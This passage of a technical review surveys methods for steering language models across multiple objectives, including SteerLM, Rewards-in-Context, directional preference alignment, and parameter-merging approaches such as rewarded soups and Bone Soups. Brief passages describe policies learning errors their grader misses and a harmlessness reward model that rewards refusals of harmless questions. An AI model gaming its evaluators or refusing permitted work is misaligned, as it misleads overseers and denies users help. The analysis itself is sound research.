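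A comparison of reading difficulty and formality gives better evidence that models link qualities a user may want to separate. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.404 when it was asked to move both in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also did worse on the opposite-direction requests. When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal as it made it harder to read.

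The study covered four models from OpenAI's GPT series (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1), OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, several versions of Llama 3, two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, and three Qwen3 models. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer ones. The finding that newer and larger models had similar side effects therefore applies only within this group.

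### Attempts to reduce the error

Chang and colleagues tried several ways to make Llama-3.1-8B follow requests more closely. More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left severe side effects. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from a single attempt. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

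The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. They used a simpler task with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and one change per request. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts not used in training.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
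| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

On average, a single response from the trained model was closer to the request than the best of 128 responses from the original model. But average side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text instead reports a fall to 0.121, which is the results table's figure for best-of-128 sampling.

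The rise in side effects may not mean that training made the rewriting worse. Before training, the model copied the source text for 135 of the 1,024 requests, and a copy has no side effects because it leaves the text unchanged. After training, the model stopped doing this. If each copy counted as zero, the original model's actual rewrites averaged about 0.169, slightly more than the trained model's 0.160.

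Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the difference in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests from 0.114 to 0.005, and they conclude that it helped the model control the two attributes independently. This is weak evidence for independent control, since the difference shrank mainly because side effects on same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317. The model did follow single requests much more closely after training.

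### Which goals to test

Chang and colleagues deliberately spread the goals in this experiment evenly over the possible changes, instead of matching how often people request each one. Benchmarks built from chat logs contain mostly common requests, so a model could do well on them and still fail people with unusual goals. Their example is that users often ask for a text to be "more formal and longer", but rarely for one that is more formal and shorter. Even sampling tests both equally and prevents a model from raising its score only by improving on the easy, frequent cases.

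Giving rare combinations as much influence as common ones makes sense if the aim is to find out where control fails, but the resulting average does not estimate how often an ordinary user will be disappointed. The researchers repeated the test without evening out the source texts and found slightly worse results. That check changed which texts the models had to rewrite, but not the requested changes. A developer could report both an even average and one weighted by how often users make each kind of request, since the two measure different things.

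### Side effects on other abilities

Steering might have side effects more harmful than a change in formality, such as making a model worse at mathematics or easier to talk into harmful answers. Measuring the four text attributes would not reveal these effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures for detecting such damage. They include fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

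One study tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most were forms of activation steering, and the rest were prompting and fine-tuning. Each method tried to make the model express a given concept, and GPT-4o-mini scored the result from 0 to 2. The researchers varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted the concept score against the average loss on eleven other measures. This is fairer than comparing each method at a single setting, where a method can look harmless just because its effect is weak.

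Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, one of the most effective activation methods raised the concept score by 1.30 points with an average loss of 0.12, on scales adjusted to be comparable. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written for it also had larger side effects. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering often expressed the concept about as well as in English, but most methods reduced the relevance of the responses more than they did in English.

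Yang and colleagues also found that some weak interventions improved other abilities, and that these gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the direction. This suggests the concepts are linked inside the model, as difficulty and formality seem to be in the rewriting experiment. Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024, and none of the 23 methods trains a policy on trade-off weights. The suite could be used to test whether raising a helpfulness weight would make a model worse at mathematics, but this has not yet been done.

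### Graders and averages

All these measures depend on the scorer, and often the same scorer was used to train the policy. For one task, Karouzos and Aletras trained models to rewrite comments so that they revealed less about the writer. One score measured how much of the original wording survived, and a language model judged whether clues to attributes such as age remained. The same two scorers then graded the finished models. A policy trained this way can learn to produce errors the grader misses, which raises its score even if the text is no more private. Karouzos and Aletras warn that the scores do not show that the rewrites prevent someone from inferring such attributes. Grading by people, or by a model not used in training, would be a better test.

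Fixed formulas have the same problem, but they make it easier to see. After reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues' model made one news text less formal by filling it with adverbs and interjections, in phrases such as "totally getting roasted". The average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the text's Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Most readers would probably call the new version sloppier rather than harder to read. When the researchers asked a small language model to compare original and rewritten texts, its answers matched the formulas 84% of the time on length but only 67% on lexical diversity.

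Averages can also hide how a model behaves on a single prompt. Karouzos and Aletras trained one model to trade off helpfulness and harmlessness. Across its eleven settings, its average harmlessness score never fell as harmlessness got more weight. But when they asked it about manipulation techniques in marketing, the grader's harmlessness score fell from 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness to 5.8 with equal weights, although the user had asked for more caution. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined to answer and scored 10.6.

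One example can't show how common this is, and most papers report only averages. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that activation steering at standard strengths had no meaningful effect on about a quarter of the prompts tested. A much higher strength affected nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

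## Training on requested scores and attributes

A target score lets a user ask for a specific level of an attribute, such as "humour 3 out of 5". Trade-off weights express priorities instead, such as humour mattering more than brevity. Because any weight on humour rewards more of it without limit, a user who wants only a little can only weight another objective against it and hope the balance produces the right amount.

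However, to use target scores well, the user has to know which scores are achievable for each question. In the wine example, a request for 7 on both helpfulness and brevity matches the five short steps, which equal weights also select. If the user asks for the capital of France, a one-word answer might score 10 on both. Equal weights select that answer, but a user who requests 7 on both is literally asking for a worse one. On a harder question, there may be no answer that reaches 7 on both.

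Target scores are easy to build into training, because any scored response can serve as an example of its own scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach from reward-conditioned reinforcement learning and cites *Decision Transformer*, a 2021 paper that treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. In this kind of training, a developer collects recorded attempts at a task, labels each with the reward it earned, and trains a model to reproduce the attempt when given the label. After training, the user supplies a high reward as the label to get good behaviour. Bad attempts are also useful, because the model learns from them what a low label means.

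### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied this idea to chatbots at Nvidia, in four steps.

They first trained an attribute predictor, a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs scores for the response. They trained it on Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had rated each response on 13 attributes. The researchers kept seven of these, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. The predictor outputs a line of text that begins, for example, "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".

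The predictor then labelled the 48,800 Open Assistant conversations and 348,600 more from HH-RLHF, which had no attribute scores. Using one predictor for both datasets also evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.

In the third step, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model to write each response y when given the prompt x and the attribute scores v. Training minimises

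−Σ log π(y | x, v)

which is ordinary fine-tuning with a longer prompt. It needs no reinforcement learning, and the model can learn from poor responses because their low scores mark them as poor.

In the last step, a bootstrapping round, Dong and colleagues took the combinations of attribute values in their data that had a quality of 9 and had the model write several responses to each prompt under randomly chosen combinations. The predictor scored the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the model again on the responses paired with these scores. A response generated for a requested quality of 9 but scored 6 therefore became an example of a quality of 6.

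On 80 prompts judged by GPT-4, a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, against 94.2% for a 30-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning. But every test prompt set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. The result is evidence that SteerLM works well at that one setting, but it doesn't show whether requesting a humour score of 3 produces a response with that level of humour.

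Low scores can be useful. Dong and colleagues give the example of game characters who are meant to be rude. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could also request harmful scores, and that every method of this kind has this risk.

*HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM's design to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with scores from 0 to 4, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses SteerLM-style attribute lists as a baseline. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and wrote text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text low probability. DPO did not have this problem. This version of SteerLM collected training responses differently from the original, so Dong and colleagues' models may not have drifted as much.

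### A request that nothing in the data meets

Suppose the training data contain two kinds of response. One scores 9 on helpfulness and 3 on brevity, and the other scores 4 on helpfulness and 9 on brevity. A user requests a score of 9 on both.

Training does not guarantee how a model will respond to the label (9, 9), because SteerLM minimises a loss summed over the training examples, and none of them has that label. A model could respond to it in any way and fit the training data equally well, so its behaviour depends on how the network generalises from the labels it has seen. It might write a long helpful answer, a short unhelpful one, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. It might even write something better than any example, if it has learned separately what makes a text helpful and what makes it short. Yang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in a test with a single reward,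 where requesting higher scores generally produced higher scores. They think a model may be able to exceed the scores in its data.

Whether a request can be met also depends on the prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no verbosity. The same scores might be easy to reach on a simple factual question, so a developer can't just publish one list of permitted scores for all prompts.

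SteerLM's bootstrapping round does little to help in this case. It takes its requests from combinations already in the data, so it would never request (9, 9). If it did, and the model wrote a response scoring (7, 7), that response would enter the training data under the label (7, 7). This would give the model another example of scores it can achieve, but no example of how to handle a request it can't meet.

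*HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that the original method does not enforce the requested attributes, and introduces SteerLM 2.0 to correct this. The correction starts from Bayes' rule, which turns a predictor of attributes into a rule for choosing responses:

P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(a | x)

Here P(a | x, y) is the probability that the attribute predictor gives response y the scores a. The trained model writes several responses to each prompt and is then trained further to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and those in the formula.

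Because a predictor is never completely certain, the formula gives an answer even for (9, 9). Suppose the predictor's error on each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and both kinds of response are equally common to begin with. The (9, 3) response is 6 points from the request and the (4, 9) response is 5 points from it, so the formula gives the (4, 9) response a probability of 80%. With a standard deviation of 1, this rises to more than 99%. An impossible request thus becomes a request for the nearest available scores. This is predictable, but the user gets a response five points less helpful than requested without ever having said that brevity mattered more.

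### Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues designed Rewards-in-Context around trade-offs between objectives. They score every response in the data with a separate reward model for each objective, then rescale each objective's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They write the scores into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, and fine-tune the model to produce the response. These scores are finer than SteerLM's, which are whole numbers from a single predictor.

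This first stage runs into the same shortage as the example above. In HH-RLHF, most responses have middling scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and few lie near the front. Yang and colleagues therefore add online rounds, in which the model writes new training data:

1. They pick random training prompts and request the highest score on every objective except one, which gets a random target.
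2. The model writes responses, and the reward models score them.
3. They discard any response that falls below a threshold on every objective, and fine-tune on what remains together with original data that passes the same filter. The threshold can be, for example, the score that 70% of responses fail to exceed.

The filter can discard the best response for users who want a balance. With thresholds of 7.5 on both objectives, it keeps responses that score (9, 3) and (4, 9) but discards one that scores (7, 7), which has the highest total when the objectives are weighted equally.

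At inference, users state trade-off weights, but the model only understands target scores, so the method needs a rule to translate one into the other. The simplest is a straight line from the lowest score in the data to the highest:

target = r_min + w · (r_max − r_min)

Yang and colleagues found that this gave poor trade-offs, and derived an alternative from an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be the score on objective i, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest. They choose the scores that maximise Σ wᵢzᵢ under the constraint

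(Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The constraint stands in for the unknown front. With two objectives and p = 2, it is a quarter circle, and the solution is

zᵢ = wᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ²)

As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square, where every objective can reach its maximum at once. On an exact square, the best request would always be the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues therefore modified that case by hand so that the weights still matter. With N objectives, the target becomes

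- r_max, if wᵢ is at least 1/N
- r_min + N · wᵢ · (r_max − r_min), if wᵢ is smaller

The rules give quite different requests. For two objectives scored from 0 to 10:

| Weight on the first objective | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | (1, 9) | (3, 7) | (5, 5) |
| Quarter circle | (1.1, 9.9) | (3.9, 9.2) | (7.1, 7.1) |
| Modified square | (2, 10) | (6, 10) | (10, 10) |

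The paper's main experiments use the modified square, the default rule. In the hard case, helpfulness ranges from 4 to 9 in the data and brevity from 3 to 9, so equal weights produce a request for exactly (9, 9), which is impossible by design. The quarter circle would request about (7.5, 7.2), and the straight line would request (6.5, 6), the average of the two kinds of response. The modified square and the quarter circle gave similar results and both beat the straight line, so asking for too much seems to help in practice. The online rounds probably contribute, because they give the model practice with requests close to the maximum on every attribute.

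The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with pairs of objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context reached a better front than either rewarded soups or a separate reinforcement-learning run for each of five sets of weights. It also took far less computation:

| Method | GPU hours |
| --- | --- |
| Separate run for each of five sets of weights | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 622.7 |
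| Rewards-in-Context, no online rounds | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 153.2 |

Online rounds improved the front, though the model did reasonably well without them. Adding an objective lengthens the prompt and requires another reward model, but not another specialist.

### Comparing responses to the same request

Training by imitation gives a model one response for each label, without comparing how well different responses meet a request. In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed controllable preference optimization, which combines requested scores with preference training. Lee and colleagues describe it as a method in which the prompt states a desired level for each objective and fine-tuning teaches the model to follow these levels.

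Preference training can supply the missing comparison if the preferred response depends on the request. One rule is to add up how far each response's scores are from the requested levels and prefer the response with the smaller total. For a request of (9, 9), the (9, 3) response misses by 6 points, the (4, 9) response by 5, and a (7, 7) response by 4. DPO on these pairs would raise the probability of (7, 7) relative to the other two, although none of the three meets the request. For a request of (4, 9), the (4, 9) response would be preferred. If a user fixes the level of humour but wants as much helpfulness as possible, responses can be ranked by their helpfulness score minus their distance from the requested humour level.

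This still requires a response such as (7, 7) for comparison. If the data and the model's own attempts contain only the two original kinds of response, preference training can favor one over the other but can't reinforce a better compromise.

### Requesting a direction

Wang and colleagues avoid impossible requests by replacing target scores with directions. In their method, directional preference alignment, the user supplies a direction v, a list of numbers whose squares sum to one, and the model aims for the highest value of v₁r₁ + v₂r₂. A direction is a priority in the sense used above. For example, (0.8, −0.6) on helpfulness and verbosity rewards helpful answers and penalises long ones. If brevity is defined as the negative of verbosity, this direction is equivalent to trade-off weights of 57% on helpfulness and 43% on brevity, because dividing both numbers by 1.4 doesn't change which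 response ranks highest.

In the hard case, a direction that weights both scores equally, about (0.71, 0.71), gives the (9, 3) response a total of 8.5 and the (4, 9) response 9.2. A direction of (0.8, 0.6) gives them 9.0 and 8.6, so the order reverses. For any prompt, every direction has a best available response, which can serve as a training example. However, a user can no longer ask for a particular level.

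Training uses rejection sampling. For each prompt, the researchers draw five random directions, which are weightings of helpfulness and brevity that range from helpfulness alone to equal weight on both. The model writes 16 responses for each direction, a reward model scores them, and the response with the highest total becomes a training example with the direction written into its prompt. Fine-tuning on these examples produces the model that writes the next round's responses. To avoid memorisation, each round restarts from the original fine-tuned model and uses a different half of the prompts than the previous round did.

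The first round needs a model that already varies its answers on request, so Wang and colleagues used SteerLM. It generated 80 responses to each prompt under different combinations of target scores. Selection by direction then determined which responses were used for training.

They ran four rounds on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each taking about 60 GPU hours. After the first round, their model dominated both SteerLM and DPO on helpfulness and verbosity, as measured by their own reward model. All three methods started from the same model and used the same data. To test SteerLM, they chose five levels of verbosity and requested the highest helpfulness found in the data at each level. Each requested combination was achievable for some prompts, but not necessarily for the one being answered.

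On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model have different preferences. The smaller advantage under an independent judge is a reason to give less weight to the result measured with their own reward model.

### Rankings in 2026

More recent comparisons are less favourable to requested scores. Lee and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context against rewarded soups, Bone Soups, Panacea, and their own MAESTRO, all using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Bone Soups averages specialists trained on mixed rewards, and MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning to train one model on weights stated in the prompt. The table gives average hypervolume over five training runs. The pairs that include helpfulness come from BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful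 prompts.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

Rewards-in-Context came last on harmlessness and helpfulness, and almost last on humour and helpfulness. It did better on summaries, where the two reward models score responses almost independently and there is little trade-off to control.

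Its advantage in training compute also disappeared. Training took 20.12 GPU hours, slightly more than the 18.53 for rewarded soups, whereas in the 2024 experiments it had needed about a quarter as many hours as rewarded soups. Each paper ranks its own method first, so the exact order may not be reliable, but the savings clearly depend on how much compute the reinforcement learning takes in a given setup.

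Lee and colleagues then rescored the same responses with reward models that no method had used in training. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models instead of the qualities they were meant to measure. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the other methods had optimised the same reward models. The result is clearest on BeaverTails. On HH-RLHF, the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals even when the question was harmless, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and this distorted the scores for every method.

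*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on helpfulness and humour using a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Rewards-in-Context took 3.4 hours to train, compared with 143.77 hours for separate reinforcement-learning runs, and produced a smooth, evenly spread front. It generally scored lower than methods that involve no training, including a plain prompt that states the weights. The plain prompt scored well but gave uneven control.

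Luo and colleagues think the trained methods suffered from a mismatch between training and test data. Imitating the responses in HH-RLHF may also have hurt these methods, because the dataset dates from 2022 and its responses are probably worse than what Qwen3 writes unaided. Luo and colleagues may have tested a variant of Rewards-in-Context, since they describe it as putting the weights in the prompt, while the original method puts target scores there. Neither 2026 comparison includes SteerLM, controllable preference optimization or directional preference alignment.

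## Interpolating the parameters of separately trained models

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context put the user's request in the prompt. Developers can instead build the adjustment into the parameters, by training one specialist per objective and averaging the specialists in whatever proportions a user wants. Rame and colleagues proposed this method, rewarded soups, in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Copy one fine-tuned model once for each objective, and train each copy by reinforcement learning on that objective's reward alone. This produces specialists with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on.
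2. Choose merging coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are non-negative and sum to one. A developer can use the user's trade-off weights, or try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the best.
3. Compute θ = Σ λᵢθᵢ and generate text with this single network.

The averaging applies to every parameter separately. If a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.10 in the brevity specialist, and their coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, the parameter is 0.25 in the merged model. The merged model runs as fast as one specialist.

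Because the coefficients sum to one, the merged parameters can also be written as θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the shared starting model. The merged model therefore keeps only a fraction λᵢ of the parameter change that specialist i learned.

### Why averaging can work

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks can be a bad one. For example, a tiny network with parameters (a, b) might compute a·b·x from an input x. With parameters (1, 3) or (3, 1), it computes 3x, but with their average, (2, 2), it computes 4x. With parameters (1.9, 2.1) or (2.1, 1.9), it computes 3.99x, and with their average it again computes 4x. The second pair of parameters is ten times closer together than the first, and the error from averaging is a hundred times smaller.

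Rame and colleagues prove more generally that when the specialists' parameters are close together, the merged network's output is approximately the average of their outputs, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Mixing the specialists' output probabilities directly avoids this error but requires running every specialist for each response.

A shared pre-trained start keeps the specialists close. Researchers use the term linear mode connectivity for the finding that performance holds up along the straight line between two networks fine-tuned from the same start. It generally fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues extended the idea to several rewards and stated it as a working hypothesis. For all merging coefficients and every reward Rₖ,

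Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ)

If two specialists score 8 and 2 on helpfulness, for example, their even average must score at least 5.

Their other working hypothesis is that the merged models form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that they include a model for every score combination on the Pareto front of the same fine-tuning procedure.

If this Pareto-optimality hypothesis holds and a user's reward is a weighted sum Σ wᵢRᵢ, then some merging coefficients give the best possible model for that user. This lemma follows because the best model for a weighted sum lies on the Pareto front and, by the hypothesis, some merged model has the same scores.

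Under the lemma, the best coefficients can differ from the user's weights. For example, suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its specialist, at the same rate in every direction, but reward 1 falls four times as steeply as reward 2. If the user weights the two rewards equally, the best coefficients are 0.8 for the first specialist and 0.2 for the second. In an image-captioning experiment, however, using the user's weights as the coefficients was close to optimal.

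### The LLaMA experiments

The main language experiments used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with low-rank adapters. On two summarisation tasks, one reward model scored completeness and another factual faithfulness. Rame and colleagues compared interpolating between two specialists with doing a separate training run for each weighting. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, contrary to the usual convention.

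| Task | Rewarded soups | One run per weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Rewarded soups did about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit, with only two training runs. The merged models' summaries stayed fluent. For an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness specialist mentioned suspected vampires, the United Nations, the American embassy and no-go zones. The faithfulness specialist wrote one short sentence about violence, panic and death. The merged models mostly dropped details as the coefficient on faithfulness rose. The method still worked when training on news was twice as long, although longer training could in principle move the specialists too far apart to merge well.

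These tests are easy in some respects. Each output was 16 to 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence. On technical questions, film reviews and general assistance, the researchers compared the soup with a single training run on the average of two rewards, and those reward models were all trained to assess whether an answer was adequate. Scores from two such models may conflict, but much less than scores for helpfulness and harmlessness do.

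Rame and colleagues found that soups did better relative to separate runs when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, separate runs did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, a measure of caption quality. The model trained only on METEOR scored worse on the other measures. Image generation results also got worse when they added a reward inversely correlated with image quality.

### Personalized Soups and opposing preferences

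In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested merging on three pairs of preferences chosen to conflict. A response could suit a schoolchild or a doctoral student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight combinations, but they trained only six specialist models, one per preference, and averaged the parameters of the three that matched a user's choices. With ten pairs, this approach would need 20 specialists to cover 1,024 combinations.

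They used Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it on preference judgments from GPT-4. For comparison, they also trained a single model on all eight combinations, with the desired preferences stated in its prompt. The table shows how often the judges preferred the merged model, excluding ties.

| Merged model against | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
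| --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly trained model | 53.0% | 43.8% |
| Original model with the preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |

The test had 50 questions and eight combinations, so each figure comes from at most 400 comparisons. GPT-4's preference for merging over joint training is small enough to be due to chance. People preferred the jointly trained model by a larger margin. Both GPT-4 and people preferred merging to prompting alone, so the specialist models had learned something that prompting the original model did not provide.

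Jang and colleagues also report that merging stayed competitive with joint training when users added new preferences. Merging's most practical advantage is that adding a preference requires training only one new specialist model and leaves the others unchanged.

### A merged model that another model dominates

In their experiments, Rame and colleagues tested linear mode connectivity by checking whether the merged models scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores. That is a much weaker requirement than Pareto optimality. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

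R₁ = −(x² + 4y²)

R₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The specialist for R₁ is at (0, 0) and the specialist for R₂ is at (1, 1). Each scores 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other.

| Model | R₁ | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist for R₁, (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Specialist for R₂, (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Even average, (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Another model, (0.8, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Averaging the specialists' scores gives −2.5 on each reward. The evenly merged model scores higher, at −1.25, and the connectivity hypothesis also holds for every other choice of coefficients. But the model at (0.8, 0.2) dominates the evenly merged model, so the Pareto-optimality hypothesis fails. The lemma's conclusion also fails, because no merged model is best for a user with equal weights.

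This is because R₂ depends four times as strongly on x as R₁ does, while R₁ depends four times as strongly on y. A good compromise keeps x close to the second specialist's value and y close to the first specialist's. Rewarded soups applies the same coefficient to every parameter, so it can't do both.

Rame and colleagues bound this loss for quadratic rewards in which the parameters do not interact. When each specialist does equally badly on the other's reward, the best merged model's weighted total falls short of the best possible total by at most

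w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² · Δ / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M)

Here w is the trade-off weight on one of the two rewards, Δ is how much a specialist's own reward would fall if the other specialist replaced it, and M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to the same parameter. In the example, Δ = 5, M = 4 and w = 0.5, so the bound is 0.45, exactly the difference between −0.8 and −1.25.

If both rewards were equally sensitive to each parameter, M would be 1 and merging would lose nothing. With M = 10 and the same Δ, the bound rises to 0.84, and it approaches 1.25 as M grows. M is hard to measure for a real network. Rame and colleagues suggest using a different coefficient for each parameter, based on its estimated importance to each reward, but that importance is difficult to estimate for billions of parameters.

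### Bone Soups and mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, address the same loss by changing how the specialists are trained. Each specialist in a rewarded soup learns from one reward and ignores its effect on the others. In Bone Soups, specialist i instead trains on a mixed reward that gives a share β to its main objective and divides the rest equally among the other objectives:

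hᵢ = β · rᵢ + (1 − β)/(n − 1) · (sum of the other rewards)

Here n is the number of objectives. With two objectives and β = 0.7, the specialists train on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures. A user who wants a 70/30 balance should therefore get the first specialist unchanged rather than a merge with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3.

To find the right coefficients, Xie and colleagues put the specialists' mixtures into the columns of a matrix B and solve Bλ = w, which gives λ = B⁻¹w. For two objectives and β = 0.7, this simplifies to λ₁ = (w₁ − 0.3)/0.4:

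| Weight on the first objective | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient for the first specialist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Coefficient for the second specialist | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Above a weight of 0.7, the second coefficient is negative. The formula then extrapolates beyond the first specialist instead of averaging the two.

In the quadratic example, Bone Soups with β = 0.7 scores −0.81 on both rewards at equal weights, close to the best possible −0.80. With all the weight on R₁, it scores −0.23 on that reward, whereas rewarded soups would use the specialist model, which scores 0. Bone Soups is therefore better than rewarded soups in the middle of the front here, but slightly worse at the ends.

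Xie and colleagues chose β from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training each version for a fifth of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes. After merging, they moved the parameters another 10% to 50% further from the starting model, which partly makes up for the shrinking of each specialist's changes. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they report these hypervolumes, where higher is better:

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soups |
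| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Summary faithfulness and quality | 0.61 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

Both the new training and the new merging formula matter. On long question-answering tasks with a smaller model, Xie and colleagues also merged the mixed-reward specialists using the user's weights as coefficients instead of the new formula. The resulting models did worse than rewarded soups on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on two other pairs of objectives.

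The largest gain over rewarded soups was on summaries, where the two objectives barely conflict. Merging can lose a lot of reward even when the objectives don't conflict at all. Suppose a model starts at (0, 0) and the rewards are −(x − 1)² and −(y − 1)². One specialist moves to (1, 0), the other moves to (0, 1), and their even average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −0.25 on both rewards. A model at (1, 1) would score 0 on both. Averaging halves each specialist's change, although a single model could have kept both changes in full. If both specialists had instead been trained on mixtures of the two rewards, both would have moved to (1, 1).

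This explanation for the summary results is tentative. If it fully accounted for them, a separate training run for each weighting should also have clearly beaten rewarded soups on Reddit posts in the 2023 experiment, but it did not.

Lee and colleagues confirmed that Bone Soups beats rewarded soups on all three pairs, but found that the results depend on β. The front collapsed at β = 0.6, which they say the original paper suggests as the best value. This is possibly because the method extrapolates. When a user puts all the weight on one objective, β = 0.6 gives coefficients of 3 and −2, which magnify any accidental difference between the specialists. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.7 in their main comparison. They left out the extra move away from the starting model because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. Their results may therefore understate the full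 method's performance.

### Other ways to combine specialists

Three later methods change the pieces being merged or the rule for combining them.

Preference Vector, from Liang and colleagues, trains two models with DPO for each objective, one to prefer the better response and one to prefer the worse. It subtracts the second model's parameter changes from the first's and adds the difference to the starting model in adjustable amounts. The subtraction should remove what both models learned, such as the dataset's general style, and keep what separates good responses from bad ones. However, the method doubles the number of training runs.

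Chen and Kwok's Pareto Merging (2025) replaces the fixed averaging rule with a learned one. According to Karouzos and Aletras, it learns a compact structure that turns a user's weights into a merged model. Such a rule need not follow the straight line between specialists, so in the quadratic example it could in principle reach (0.8, 0.2) at equal weights.

Hierarchical experts, a method published by Li and colleagues in 2026, chooses among several adapters instead of averaging the same few for every user. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method starts from existing single-objective models, compresses their parameter changes into low-rank adapters, and merges some of these to create more experts. It then freezes the experts and trains small routers, which mix the experts closest to the requested weights. Training the routers takes little compute, but the method requires single-objective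 models that have already been trained.

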